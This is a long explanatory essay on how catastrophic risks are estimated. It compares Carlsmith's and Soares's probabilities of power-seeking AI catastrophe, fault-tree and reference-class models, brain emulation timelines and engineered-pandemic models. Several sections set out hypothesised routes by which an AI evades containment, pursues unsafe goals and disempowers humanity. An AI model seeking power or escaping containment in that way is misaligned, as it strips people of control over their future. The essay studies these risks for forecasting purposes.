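| 50% | 15.6 points | 20.7% |

Carlsmith doubts that such omissions account for as much as half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would at most double his answer. Doubling is a large correction to a probability, but moving all six premises within the ranges he considered would change his answer more.

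Soares thinks the bigger mistake is to assume that only catastrophe requires many conditions to hold. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

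Carlsmith's reply makes the same point about omitted routes. People might survive without all three conditions, for instance if the problem is easy enough for a less competent field to solve. Suppose they have a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails. The chance of survival is then 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of a list of requirements, for disaster or for safety, also has to estimate how likely the result is when some of them fail.

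*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the two approaches in general terms. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, because several conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to occur. Soares prefers a disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough to cause it.

The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many alternative routes to disaster can inflate the total probability, just as listing many stages can shrink it. If someone thinks of ten independent routes and gives each 5%, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each deserved only 1%, the total should have been under 10%. People who avoid probabilities as high as 95% probably also avoid ones as low as 0.1%, so a worried person can reach a high total by thinking of more routes.

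### Why detailed stories seem likely

A story can never be more probable than one of its parts, but people often judge that it is, an error Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Relations had to break down in both cases, but the typical estimate for the longer story was about three times as high, because the invasion gave people a reason to imagine the breakdown.

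This is a reason to distrust vivid accounts of an AI takeover. Carlsmith has some of this doubt about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". He adds that he mostly discusses it with friends and colleagues who already worry about AI, so he hears fewer objections than he might elsewhere.

Splitting the story into steps is a good remedy for the conjunction fallacy, because forecasters who must give each step a probability can see the overall probability fall. But it also makes the multiple-stage fallacy possible. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find a misleading chain of stages especially persuasive.

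Using fewer steps doesn't avoid the problem because, as Carlsmith points out, the premises of a short argument can contain hidden conditions. The last premise of his three-step version covers major damage, the failure of everyone's attempts to contain it and the permanent loss of a good future. Someone who pictures one frightening system might assign all of this a probability of 50% without thinking about how people would respond.

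In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that the right number of steps depends on the claim. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. That requires several unlikely events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. In other cases, one underlying fact makes all the steps likely, and that fact should be a premise. Forecasters of Trump's 2016 nomination, for example, would have done better to ask whether he was a very effective campaigner.

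For AI, one of Carlsmith's main candidates for such a fact is that Yudkowsky is right about things in general. This noticeably affects the total. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that Soares's estimate of 77% is right, and otherwise accepts Carlsmith's 5.1%, should put the risk at 0.1 × 77% + 0.9 × 5.1%, or about 12%. Giving the same 10% chance to a critic's estimate of zero would lower Carlsmith's figure by only half a percentage point.

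### Fault trees and adjustable models

A fault tree is a standard engineering method for combining necessary conditions with alternative routes to a disaster. Engineers start from the disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. If an AND gate joins the causes, all of them must happen; if an OR gate joins them, any one is enough. For two independent causes that each have a 30% chance, an AND gate gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and an OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. The method was first used on a large scale in a study of nuclear reactor accidents, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

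Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Near the top is an AND gate with six conditions:

- Such an AI is possible.
- People build the first version.
- Nobody contains it.
- Its builders fail to make its goals safe.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
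- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Several of these steps can happen in more than one way. For example, the first version could be a new design or a whole brain emulation, and emulation requires three further steps: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital description and running the result. Many parts of the tree also have a branch marked "other" for possibilities that nobody has listed.

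Barrett and Baum also drew gates marked "AND/OR?" where they didn't know how the steps combine. For example, people could make the AI's goals safe through measures they build in beforehand or through training while it improves. If either is enough, both have to fail for disaster to follow. If both are necessary, one failure is enough. With a 30% chance of failure for each, the answer is 9% in the first case and 51% in the second. A simple way to account for this model uncertainty is to weight each answer by the probability that its structure is right, which gives 30% if the two are equally likely.

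They did not put probabilities into the tree because many of the inputs were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. An "other" branch leaves room for surprises but doesn't show how likely they are. Even with those branches, the tree leaves out a gradual loss of power to many ordinary systems, because it requires an AI to improve itself and gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Carlsmith's chain allows for a gradual loss, although it lacks the tree's alternative routes.

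Ten years later, specialists still don't agree on the right structure. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on when to use fault trees, Bayes nets or other kinds of diagram. If two teams model the same danger with different structures, their answers are hard even to compare. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, an assumption the modellers can rarely justify. A model with six inputs has 15 pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45.

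Standard Bayes nets also can't represent feedback unless modellers extend them. Carlsmith expects accidents to lead to product recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, which would change the chance of the next accident. His chain represents this whole process with only two percentages.

A later model, built with the diagram software Analytica, keeps Carlsmith's six premises and lets users adjust the probability of each with a slider. Users can also load the answers of Open Philanthropy's reviewers of his report. The median reviewer's answers imply a risk of about 9%, but the individual totals vary widely. The program shows no result for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown, so the median excludes some of those who doubted it most. Users can replace single figures with distributions and combine the result with outside-view arguments, such as the poor record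 of past predictions of doom, but they have to choose how much weight each argument gets.

### Starting from other species and old inventions

An estimate can also start from the outside view. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff combines reference classes in different ways to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. The results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

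The estimate depends mostly on the comparison chosen for AGI. Comparing it with the arrival of a much more intelligent species gives an average of 6.7% of species lost, based on large animals that died out soon after humans reached them and on other extinctions. Comparing it with asteroids, exploding stars and other known threats to humanity gives about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. AGI might be more like the arrival of humans because, unlike an asteroid, it could pursue goals. But people will design AGI, whereas the animals that died out had no influence over how humans developed.

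A third comparison is with earlier inventions that looked threatening. None of them has wiped out humanity, but that doesn't make the risk zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n dangerous inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next one a risk of

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

Counting seven inventions gives a risk of 6.3% and counting 81 gives 0.6%, which are roughly the two ends of his range for this comparison. Someone who counts only nuclear weapons and a few other obvious candidates will get a much higher figure than someone with a long list. The figure also depends on the starting assumption. If every risk from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, seven inventions would give 11%. And nobody could have counted an invention that did cause extinction, so the absence of extinction so far is weaker evidence of safety than it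 seems.

Freitas-Groff concludes that there is a case for concern that doesn't rely on speculation, but that most of his comparisons don't support odds of doom above 50%. The first conclusion is fair if it means only that the risk isn't negligible. But Freitas-Groff's range is no narrower than the one Carlsmith got by varying his own premises, so past cases don't remove the need for a model of how the catastrophe would happen.

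### Different outcomes under one name

Averaging all these numbers would be misleading because they don't describe the same event. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes that people often group together. In human extinction, everyone dies. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over the future, though they may remain alive and even prosperous.

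These outcomes need different explanations. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive, even in remote places. People could become disempowered without any disaster, by handing over one decision after another until they could not take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate AI that pursues the wrong goals from human misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers. They decline to give a probability of extinction, and argue that a universal formula would hide the differences between these routes.

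| Estimate | What it measures | By | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe through power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% |
| Freitas-Groff | Human extinction caused by AGI | 2070 | 0.01–17% |
| Freitas-Groff | Share of humanity's resources that AGI controls | 2070 | 5–60% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |

Carlsmith's 5% estimate of catastrophe includes futures in which people lose power but stay alive. If one in five of the catastrophes killed everyone, his chance of extinction would be 1%, which is consistent with the 5%. Averaging the two numbers to get 3% would be a mistake because they are probabilities of different events, and adding them would count extinction twice.

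An average share of 20% could mean that AGI will certainly control a fifth of all resources while people keep the rest, or that it has a one in five chance of controlling everything. The share is therefore not a probability of catastrophe. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between his figures for extinction and for control, which is a very wide range.

Modellers also disagree about whether losing control is a catastrophe in itself. Carlsmith puts the probability that it is at 95%. Barrett and Baum assume for the purposes of their tree that it isn't, and count a catastrophe only if the AI goes on to cause one. This difference alone could give the two models different totals for the same beliefs about technology.

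Estimates are also hard to compare when they assume different conditions. Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If somebody can, his figure is 7.9%, which is the one to compare with estimates that assume advanced AI. Freitas-Groff's headline figures are for 2070, but the calculations behind them cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI is invented, so readers have to decide how much to adjust for the chance that it arrives late or never.

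Carlsmith's and Soares's totals are easier to compare because Soares answered Carlsmith's questions for the same year. But Soares said he used his own, somewhat different concept of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's definition. He would also give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070, so part of his 77% depends on the deadline.

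## Estimates for brain emulation and engineered viruses

Carlsmith and Soares had little to measure, because nobody has built the kind of system they were writing about. Forecasters of brain emulation and engineered viruses have more data. Neuroscientists can count the neurons they have mapped and add up what the maps cost. Biosecurity researchers can count trained biologists and test what novices can do in a laboratory. These two subjects are therefore a good place to check whether Fermi-style estimates deserve more trust when some of their inputs are measurable.

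### What an emulation forecast has to estimate

An emulation has to behave like a particular brain by going through the same internal steps. A program that only produces the same outputs is a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer.

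The distinction comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. To emulate a brain, researchers would have to scan it, turn the scan into a working model and run the model on a powerful enough computer. All three tasks depend on how much detail the model needs. It may be enough to copy which neurons connect to which and how strongly, or the model may also need the chemistry inside each cell.

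Nobody knew in 2008 how much biological detail an emulation would need, so the roadmap's estimates of the required computing power ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. Processors have become about three times as fast every two years. At that rate, it takes 63 years to get from the bottom of the range to the top, so two people who agree about computers can expect emulation at dates that far apart if they disagree about the biology.

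### Sandberg's simulation of arrival dates

Six years later Anders Sandberg turned these requirements into a Monte Carlo simulation. As Sandberg (2014) explains in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, each run draws its inputs at random:

- The level of detail centres on the electrical behaviour of individual neurons, which was the consensus at the roadmap's workshop, and typically varies by one level either way.
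- The budget for computers lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
- Computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of past data, so that growth eventually stops.
- Serious research on scanning starts at some point in the following 30 years and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
- Learning to turn scans into working models starts at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years.

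Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is in place. Suppose that in one run a project can afford enough computing power in 2050, scanning works by 2042 and the neuroscience is ready in 2055. Emulation then arrives in 2055 in that run, and cheaper computers would not bring the date forward.

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In 20% of the runs, computers never became powerful enough. Among the rest, the median date was 2064, and only 2.4% of the probability fell before 2040. He repeated the exercise with an older set of computing data, and again with a curve that never levels off.

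| Computing data and curve | Runs that never have enough computing power | Median date in the other runs | Middle half of dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer data, growth levels off | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| Older data, growth levels off | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Growth never levels off | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

The second row is less optimistic than the first once failed runs are counted. Its median is five years earlier, but that median leaves out the half of the runs that fail. Counting every run, the chance of emulation is 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2080 in the first row, but only 0.49 × 75% = 37% by 2074 in the second.

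The economist Robin Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *Computing cost floor soon* that the curve's shape forces the cost of computing to hit a permanent floor within decades. In Sandberg's third version, removing the floor delays the median date for emulation by about fifty years. This is because a steady exponential has to fit the slow progress of earlier decades as well as the faster progress since 2000, so it grows more slowly in the years that matter. All three versions use real measurements of computer performance, but the choice of data and curve still moves the median by 56 years.

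The curves also give strange results far from the data. For 2100, the model's 90% range for computing power per dollar spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, one dollar buys about 300 times the computing power that a kilogram of matter could provide under one of the physical limits Sandberg cites.

He wants readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. He doesn't estimate the probability that emulation is impossible for some reason other than hardware, because he doesn't think anybody can. The neuroscience input troubles him most, because forecasters normally look up how long similar projects took, and he thinks nobody will know which projects are similar until much of the work is done.

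### What brain researchers have learned since

Computing has kept up fairly well. El Capitan, a supercomputer in the class that costs about $600 million, performs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than a thousand times the roadmap's lowest requirement. That price is within Sandberg's budget. One team used about 14,000 graphics chips to run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team worked out the network's connections from brain scans with a resolution of 3 mm, which is too coarse to emulate any particular person's brain.

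However, Sandberg modelled only processing speed and assumed that computers would have enough memory for an emulation many years before they were fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory, and the speed at which chips exchange data, the main hardware obstacles for brains the size of a mammal's. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power of a leading supercomputer from 2004 but only 540 times the memory. Even an accurate projection of processing speed therefore doesn't help much in forecasting when emulation will be possible.

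Brain scanning has improved a great deal from a very low base. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a worm with 300 neurons and a fruit fly with about 140,000. The largest piece of mouse brain they have reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre. The largest human piece is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Checking each neuron took an expert more than three and a half hours. At that rate a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, so emulating one depends on AI doing nearly all of the checking.

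The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Sandberg put no limit on what a project could spend on scanning. If scanning had to fit within the $1 billion he allowed for computers, mapping each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would have to cost about a cent, 10,000 times less than in the zebrafish. At the average pace since 1986, a fall that large would take another seventy years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a much faster fall, to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still mean nearly $100 billion for one person's brain. A newer method, which swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see the connections, might cost far less. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, estimates about $4 billion at current prices for an optimised version.

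Sandberg's expected start date for serious scanning has also moved later. If every date between 2014 and 2044 was equally likely, the average was 2029. Nobody has yet begun scanning a whole human brain in enough detail to see its connections, and excluding the years through 2026 moves the average to 2035. A later start delays emulation only in the runs where scanning or neuroscience finishes last, which were 43% of the total.

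The neuroscience is harder to judge. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated the worm faithfully. The best model reproduces its zigzag crawl but can't learn. This is discouraging for human brain emulation, but the forty-year timescale is a little unfair because the tools for switching a worm's neurons on and off with light date only from 2005. Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. One team built a model of its brain from the wiring diagram, with a single adjustable number, and 91% of the 164 predictions they checked were correct, though these concerned well-studied behaviours such as feeding and grooming.

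In animals this small, researchers can hope to record most of the neurons and compare the recordings with the model. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. A human emulation would therefore need a reliable way to infer what a neuron does from what it looks like, and nobody has one. Most existing models also keep the strength of the connections between neurons fixed, so even an otherwise perfect copy would form no new long-term memories.

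Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's runs. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. If that's right, the date depends mostly on the input that Sandberg was least able to estimate.

Max Schons, who helped write the 2025 report, guessed that the first human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. The guess appeared in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay released alongside the report. Schons assumes that researchers will first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, and adds that human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than this guess. After a decade of measurements, specialists are about as unsure of the date as Sandberg was.

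AI could change all of these dates. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AGI will come well before emulation, probably within five to ten years. It estimates that emulation would then take at least another year or so, because neurons need months to grow and tissue needs weeks of chemical preparation. On that view, emulation might arrive in the 2030s. Sandberg's model gives almost no probability to that decade, but like The Uncertain Future, it doesn't account for AI speeding up the research.

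### From arrival to harm

Sandberg's model gives no probability of catastrophe, but two of its outputs are relevant to estimating one. The first is how much warning people would get. If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will have emulated mice and monkeys years before they can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress.

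The model's second output is the number of emulations a million dollars would run on the day the first one works. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, that number is at most one. If hardware is ready early, computers keep getting cheaper until the science is ready too. A million dollars would then typically run fewer than a thousand copies, but the model also produces outcomes with billions. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases. A sudden supply of billions of cheap workers would be more disruptive than a single very expensive one.

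To estimate the risk, someone would still have to guess how likely emulations are to cause a disaster once they exist, because the brain maps provide no evidence about this. That probability could depend on whether thieves can steal copies or the computers that run them, who owns the first ones, and whether people have already built more capable AI. With Sandberg's 40% chance of emulation by 2064 (half of the 80% of runs that succeed), a 1% chance of disaster gives a risk of 0.4%, and a 20% chance gives 8%.

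### Counting the people who could start a pandemic

Models of engineered viruses get to the harm more directly, because an attack is harmful by definition. The simplest one has two inputs. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that E people have the means to end civilisation and that each has the same small probability P of using it in any year. The chance that civilisation survives y years is

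(1 − P)^(E × y)

and it has an even chance of lasting about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

Sotos, a physician, estimated E using PubMed, a database of medical research. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million people published papers on genetic techniques, and nearly 180,000 of them published at least five. He had no data for P, so he tried various values.

| People with the means | If 1 in 10 million acts each year | If 1 in 1 billion acts each year |
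| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 700 years | 70,000 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1.56 million | 4 years | 450 years |

The measured input, the PubMed figures, is less solid than it looks, because publishing on genetics doesn't give anybody the power to end civilisation. The figures show how many people might be able to misuse a discovery that nobody has made. Sotos puts today's value of E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia with their nuclear weapons. He also assumes that every attack succeeds completely, though he allows for better defences by reducing E.

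He argues that his results are a best case, because allowing P to vary around its average would only shorten civilisation's life. This is true if P varies from person to person, since one individual who is certain to act is enough to end civilisation, but not if P is the same for everyone but unknown. Suppose there are 10,000 people and P is 1 in 10 million. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then 37%. If P is instead equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10 million, its average is unchanged, but the chance of survival rises to 57%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. Using a single best guess for P when its shared value is uncertain therefore overstates the long-run danger.

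Estimating a risk by several methods can show how much the result depends on the method. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the yearly risk of human extinction from biotechnology in three ways: from a survey of experts, from the risk of accidents in research on dangerous viruses, and by extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. The results differed by several orders of magnitude. The third method uses the most data, but it extrapolates from events that killed comparatively few people to one that would kill everyone.

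### GovAI's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks a narrower question. His model, published by the research organisation GovAI, covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose, and estimates how much AI might add to the danger. It has six inputs:

- the number of people in each of three groups (biologists with laboratory doctorates, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else he considers relevant)
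- the share of each group with the technical ability
- the share whom somebody would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

This is a more detailed version of Sotos's model. The first three inputs together give E, and the fourth is P, which Righetti puts at between 1 in 100 million and 3 in 10 million, depending on the group. He drew on past attacks, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists.

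His central estimate is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work, and also helps people plan. This would raise the number of capable people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability sevenfold, to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

| | Yearly chance, current conditions | Yearly chance, with AI help and no new safeguards |
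| --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Eleven reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Righetti's first one spans a factor of 70, even though he has data for some of his inputs, such as the number of people with a doctorate in biology. He can't look up how many of them would try to start an epidemic.

The reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave estimates close to his. Their agreement is less reassuring than independent estimates would be, because they were reviewing his analysis and his numbers may have anchored theirs.

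Righetti's figures also describe a much milder disaster than Sotos's. Righetti's epidemic kills about 2.5 million people (range 100,000 to 10 million). With 10,000 capable people and a P of 1 in 10 million, Sotos's model gives a 0.1% yearly chance that civilisation ends, nearly as high as Righetti's chance of an epidemic. Since mild disasters should be far more common than total ones, the two models can hardly both be right about the same world.

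### The test that AI passed

The largest survey of experts on this subject is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), by Williams, Righetti and colleagues. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that estimate would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

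The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The two percentages are consistent only if the experts thought an early pass was unlikely. If the risk was 0.2% without a pass and 1.5% with one, an overall risk of 0.3% implies about an 8% chance of an early pass. That figure is approximate, because medians from a group don't have to average out exactly. Someone who held these views and then learned that AI had passed should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%.

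After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a second group of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar event in 2028. The group's median estimate, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, was again 0.3%, far below 1.5%. These were different people, so nobody had necessarily contradicted themselves. But what people say they would believe if something happened may be a poor guide to what they believe once it has. In early 2025, a pass probably suggested an AI that was also formidable in many other ways.

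Parry and colleagues focused mainly on a randomised trial that measured something closer to Righetti's second input. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five and four people.

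With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. It does rule out the forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 21 people succeeding. The virologists, who knew most about the work, had made the least accurate forecasts, 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

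AI did much better than experts expected on a written test and much worse at helping novices in a laboratory. The second result is closer to what an attacker would need, but it is more out of date, because AI has improved greatly since the summer of 2025. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026. They also said that a success rate of 25%, against 5% without AI, would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.7%. A new trial could therefore change the estimate within months, whereas nobody has a similarly quick way to test Carlsmith's premises.

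Safeguards change the estimated risk about as much as AI does. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do the necessary laboratory work. This fell to 0.4% if the AI was protected against misuse and companies selling synthetic DNA were legally required to screen their customers and orders, though nobody has tested that part of the forecast.

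### Which inputs rest on data

| | Measured | Partly measured | Guessed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI | Growth in computing power, length of tasks AI completes | How soon AI can do most work | Difficulty of making AI safe, chance that people lose control for good |
| Brain emulation | Computer performance, cost of mapping a neuron | Time and money needed to scan a human brain | Level of detail needed, time to understand it, chance of harm |
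| Engineered viruses | Number of trained people, novices' success in one trial | How many people have the ability, how often attackers tried in the past | How many would try in future, chance of an epidemic, number of deaths |

In all three subjects, the estimates lack data for the steps closest to the catastrophe. The virus models have data for later steps than the other two, because researchers can run experiments on what people are able to do. Cybersecurity specialists have data for even later steps, from decades of records of real attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the number of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so the estimates for biology have to rely on experts reasoning about attacks that never happened.

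Some modellers now ask language models to answer as if they were those experts. Jackson and colleagues report that the models' answers can correlate closely with human ones, which makes the models a cheap substitute. This correlation doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because the human groups disagree with each other and nobody can check the human or model answers against real events.

Measuring one input precisely also helps less when another is more uncertain. Suppose we know the number of capable people to within a factor of 10 and the yearly chance that one of them acts to within a factor of 100. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 170. Counting the capable people perfectly would reduce that only to 100, while narrowing the yearly chance to within a factor of 10 would reduce it to about 26.

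Data on the frequency of attempts arrive more slowly than data on any other input. Multiplying Righetti's central values for his three groups gives about one attempt every sixty years under current conditions. Even if that rate is exactly right, there is a 37% chance of seeing no attempts in the next sixty years, and if attempts were ten times rarer, there would usually be none in that period either.

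## How to express uncertainty in a speculative model

When nobody has measured the most important input, a modeller has to choose how to express a guess about it. The guess can be a single number, a range or a distribution, and it can be correlated with the other guesses or independent of them. These choices can change the answer by a factor of ten, even when nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

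### Mean and median

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two things go wrong. The modeller thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two probabilities are independent, there are four equally likely combinations.

| First input | Second input | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the four risks is 25% and the median is 9%. Multiplying the average value of each input also gives 25% (0.5 × 0.5). So when the inputs are independent, replacing their averages with distributions doesn't change the mean risk. But the distributions also show that the risk is probably well below the mean and might be far above it.

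The probability of a catastrophe is the mean, 25%, as an insurance example shows. An insurer might cover 10,000 separate technologies, each with this same uncertainty, and pay out $100 whenever one of them causes its catastrophe. About 2,500 of them would, costing the insurer $250,000. A premium of $25 per technology would cover this, but a premium of $9 would bring in only $90,000. The median, 9%, is the value that the risk would be equally likely to be above or below if it were calculated from the true inputs.

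### An empty galaxy

Fermi also gave his name to a puzzle about aliens, in which the mean really is misleading. In 1950 he asked colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was, since a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain plenty of civilisations. People usually estimate the number with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the puzzle comes from giving each factor a single value.

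Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, a given star has a one in a billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they drew the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

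The mean is 100 civilisations whether the factors are fixed or random. But with random factors the median is only about 9, and a few low draws are enough to bring the expected number below one. The mean stays high because some draws produce galaxies with many civilisations, but those draws don't make an empty galaxy any less likely.

Sandberg and colleagues did something similar with real estimates from the literature on the Drake equation, where published answers run from 0.0003 civilisations to 100 million. For each factor, they picked one published value at random, multiplied the picks together and repeated this many times. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% were below one. Anyone who takes this literature seriously should therefore not be very surprised to find the galaxy empty. Sandberg and colleagues think the true uncertainty is much wider,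 because the chance that life begins on a suitable planet could lie anywhere within a range of at least 200 orders of magnitude.

### Can the same method dissolve AI risk?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a writer with a background in health economics, applies this method to AI. It was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for changing its mind. The Future Fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds AGI, and said that an answer of 3%, for example, would greatly change its plans. The essay's best estimate was about 1.6%, and it concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

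In a survey, 42 readers of forums that discuss AI risk gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Each of 5,000 simulated forecasts was the product of six answers, one picked at random from the respondents for each step. A single low answer makes the product low, and a high answer on another step can't make up for it. Six steps at 60% give 4.7%. Changing one to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back to only 1.3%. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more.

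The mean of these forecasts was 9.7%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. The author got the headline figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds and takes the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts. For the four risks in the first table, it gives 12.5%, half the mean.

Several readers objected that a funder needs the mean, and they were right, because the uncertain quantity in the essay is itself the probability of the event. If that probability is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the event has an 18% chance of happening. In the Fermi paradox, the uncertain quantity is a number of civilisations, and we can't work out the chance that there are none from the average alone.

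The geometric mean also gives extremely confident forecasters a lot of influence. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.001%, the mean is 5% and the geometric mean of the odds is about 0.1%. If the second forecaster says one in a billion instead, the mean is still 5% but the geometric mean falls to about 0.001%. The essay's result was similarly sensitive to extreme answers, rising from 1.6% to about 7% when the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

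The case for the geometric mean is stronger when several people forecast the same event from different information. Jaime Sevilla, who studies ways of combining forecasts, recommends it as the default and says it did better than the ordinary mean in two large tests. But he recommends the ordinary mean for combining models whose assumptions contradict each other, and people who disagree about AI often have such models.

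A second objection is that disagreement among respondents isn't the same as one person's uncertainty. One respondent might think that making AI safe is like a coin toss, with a 50% chance of success whatever anyone learns beforehand. Another might think it is either very easy or nearly impossible, but not know which. Both answer 50%. A survey of people like the first would produce the same distribution of answers as a survey of people like the second, although only the second group believes that the true risk is probably very high or very low. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how likely we are to live in a low-risk world, even if every respondent is well informed.

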